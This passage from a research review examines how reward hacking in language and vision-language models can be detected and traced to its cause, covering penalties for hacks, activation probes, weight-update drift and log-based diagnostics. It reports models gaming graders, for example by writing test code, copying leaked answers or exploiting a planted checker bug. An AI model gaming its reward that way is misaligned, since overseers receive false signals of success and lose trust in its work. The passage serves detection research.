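$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a successful hack with $z = 1$ receives about −1.6 points instead of 3.5. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate on test problems fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent, and the share of problems it solved honestly rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. Penalising responses that another language model judged to be hacking lowered the hacking rate almost as much, to 31.6 per cent.

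Wu and Tang had no policy with a dataset shortcut for comparison, so they could not test whether the direction is specific to grader exploitation. It might be, since the example sentences describe gaming a metric. A useful control would score a model that picks an answer by a familiar cue while its grader works correctly. Another would score honest responses that contain test code, because hacking responses also differ from ordinary solutions by containing it.

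Ordinary retraining again identifies the cause more directly than the activations do. After Phi-4-mini was trained on the same problems without access to the tests, it hacked in only 2.5 per cent of cases when given access. Securing the grader prevented nearly all the hacking, which is the result expected in the retraining test if the cause is grader exploitation.

### Signals that appear without a grader

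Activations can also signal "reward hacking" in a model that never trained against a grader. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three text models on written examples of reward hacking, mixed in varying proportions with ordinary instructions. They fed the activations to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as many features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier then used these features to estimate, at each token, whether the model was hacking.

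For models trained on at least some hacking examples, the classifier's F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts was between 0.76 and 0.96. These models learned the behaviour by imitation, not by exploiting a grader, so the classifier recognises a kind of response regardless of how the model learned it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that directions found in coding tasks also reduce reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. This generality is encouraging for detection, but it may make the signal less useful for finding a particular cause.

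Activations can sometimes show that a model is recalling an answer, which relevance maps of the input can't. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models that improve even with spurious rewards, as Qwen2.5-Math did with random ones. They traced the improvement to layers 18 to 20, which trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions, and to later layers that adapt to the result. The memorised solutions suggest contaminated data, but the training with spurious rewards activated them, so locating the mechanism doesn't tie the failure to a single stage of training.

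Evidence from inside the grader is easier to interpret. *HARVE* (2026) finds directions in a text reward model's activations that correspond to known exploits, then removes them from the weights that turn activations into a score. If such a direction raises the score of bad responses, the grader has a flaw, but this doesn't show whether a policy has learned to exploit it.

### Drift in the parameter updates

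Unlike a single checkpoint, a series of checkpoints contains some of the training history. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, measure how much the direction of learning changes. They subtract a layer's starting weights from its weights at step $t$ and decompose the difference:

$$\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

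The vector $u_1$, which goes with the largest $\sigma_i$, is the main direction in which training has changed the layer's output. The similarity between this direction at step 20 and at step 80 is 1 if it stayed the same and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath problems with leaked answers. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Using the five main directions instead of one gave the same pattern.

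The timing probably explains part of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the leaked answers reached a reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the policy changed its strategy between the two measurements. Suppose a simplified layer has two directions, and learning to calculate moves the weights by $(1, 0)$ by step 20, then learning to copy adds $(0, 2)$ by step 80. The total update, $(1, 2)$, has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ to the first. Because this drift comes from the change in strategy, it would be small in a policy that copied from the first step and could be large in one that switched to a better honest method.

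Drift can therefore show a change in direction, but it doesn't distinguish grader exploitation from dataset shortcuts. Because the leak was in the prompts, the hacking run resembles a dataset shortcut, and the study had no run with a flawed grader and clean prompts. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

Another method restricted updates to directions learned during brief supervised training on clean data. After two passes through the leaky data, ordinary training had reduced the true reward to zero, while the restricted runs kept it at 0.51 to 0.53. This is useful if clean examples are scarce, but someone has to know which examples are clean.

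Data attribution, which traces a behaviour back to individual training examples, would be more specific. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses it to filter out responses that earned a reward through spurious reasoning. *D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on self-driving agents, distinguishes it from methods that change the reward and compare the resulting policies. In reinforcement learning, though, each training record contains a prompt, a response and a score, so when a record is influential, either the data or the grader could be the cause. An investigator could rescore the most influential records with an oracle. If the new scores mostly match the originals, the data are the more likely cause. If the oracle rejects many responses that the grader accepted, the grader is the more likely cause.

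### When reading the output is enough

Inspecting activations is worthwhile only if it reveals something that the output doesn't. In a small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a planted bug in the answer checker, which also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model exploited the bug only after the researcher printed the wrong result in the prompt, showed an example of copying it and made the sums harder. The hacking rate then rose from 0 to 100 per cent within about five training steps.

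A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected the hacking with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. At the last token before the response, where a probe could have given an early warning, its AUROC was only 0.565. When the researcher required written steps, hoping to produce a better-disguised hack, the model learned to do the calculation instead of hacking.

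This evidence comes from one tiny model and one run of each experiment, so larger models may well learn subtler hacks. The result also depends on the hack producing a wrong answer, which anyone who can recompute the sum will notice. A policy that answers a chart question correctly from the question's wording alone would pass the same check. Probes could add more in such cases, although running the policy on an edited chart may be simpler.

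### Hacking or harmless change

A warning signal should also not trigger when a policy improves. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests whether records of an old policy's games can show if a new policy is hacking. In Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word, yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place, and the flawed grader overvalued them. Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy by reinforcement learning failed, so the hackers were instead trained to imitate a program that collected yellow tiles. One solved more games than the starting model (64.5 against 53.0 per cent) but took so many turns that its score for fast solving fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

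The study gives each of 2,000 logged games a weight $w$, which is the probability of its moves under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. The effective share of the log that is still informative about the new policy is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{n \sum w^2}.$$

It is 1 if all $n$ weights are equal and $1/n$ if a single game carries all the weight. The study also counted how often the new policy chose words that the old one almost never chose:

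| New policy | ESS | Share of unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed, harmless | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse player, not hacking | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Three hackers | 0.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effective sample size (ESS) fell below the study's threshold of 0.05 for all the hacking policies, but also for the much better player, because it mainly measures distance from the old policy. When the study compared a hacking policy with a harmless one at a similar distance, none of six diagnostics passed the study's test for being specific to hacking.

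The share of unfamiliar words separates the groups in the table, but it could miss a hacker that exploits familiar words or flag a good new strategy that uses unfamiliar ones. The study used one seed, and it withdrew an earlier example of a hacker after two repetitions showed almost no loss in the true score. It also didn't include a policy with a dataset shortcut. The study identified hacking by having policies play new games and comparing both scores.

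### Vision-language equivalents

The closest vision-language work concerns dataset shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues, who paired each robot instruction with its own camera viewpoint, also measured whether the policy's activations follow the instruction or the viewpoint. Let $h$ be the average final-layer activation for the action tokens when instruction and viewpoint conflict. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average for training scenes with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for scenes with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

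$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}.$$

The margin is −1 if $h$ matches the instruction's average and 1 if it matches the viewpoint's. Across seven policies and three sizes of viewpoint difference, the robot attempted the wrong task more often when the margin was higher (rank correlation 0.83). The researchers also blocked the action tokens from attending to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. This showed that the image shifted the activations towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the policy that never took the shortcut, the instruction shifted them back in later layers.

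This method identifies a shortcut without running the robot, but the investigator must already know the cue and have scenes where it conflicts with the instruction. The policies learned by imitation, so the experiment can't show what the margin would be if a grader had rewarded the policies for following the viewpoint.

Probes can also help distinguish a shortcut from inability. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pictures in which the correct count of something differs from the familiar one. When Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe on an intermediate layer favoured the correct count in 49.8 per cent of cases for the 3B model and 62.5 per cent for the 7B. In those cases, the information had apparently reached the language model, but later layers overrode it.

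In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for responses that don't depend on the image. They labelled a response a "mirage" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A linear probe identified mirages with 72.2 per cent accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2 per cent in a 32B Qwen model. Given the difference between a mirage and a non-mirage response about the same image, the best probes reached 91.8 and 77.4 per cent. That task is easier, and an investigator with only one response couldn't use the method. The labels are also imperfect, because a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it.

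Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two forms, one in which the model relies on the text and one in which it represents an imaginary picture. This distinction doesn't correspond to the one between dataset shortcuts and grader exploitation. For robots, *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) use sparse autoencoders to link internal features to failed attempts. These links can flag a failure but don't trace it to a reward or a dataset. Xu's video study did vary the reward, but the differences it found in hidden activations were within sampling error.

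A decisive vision-language experiment would need policies that behave alike for different reasons. With the coloured-bar charts, researchers could train one group of policies using an accurate answer checker on charts where the tallest bar is nearly always red. They could train a second group on charts with random colours, using a grader that gives 1 point for naming the tallest bar and 1.5 for naming the red one. Both groups should learn to name the red bar, the first through a dataset shortcut and the second through grader exploitation. Yao and colleagues already have many of the tools for this experiment.

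The researchers would then compute fingerprints, activations and update directions for both groups on the same recoloured charts and fixed responses. Each group would need several random seeds, because even runs with the same flaw end up with different weights. If a classifier trained on some of the runs could identify the flaw behind the remaining ones, the model's internals would carry information about the cause. If it couldn't, an investigator would have to rely on training records and retraining.
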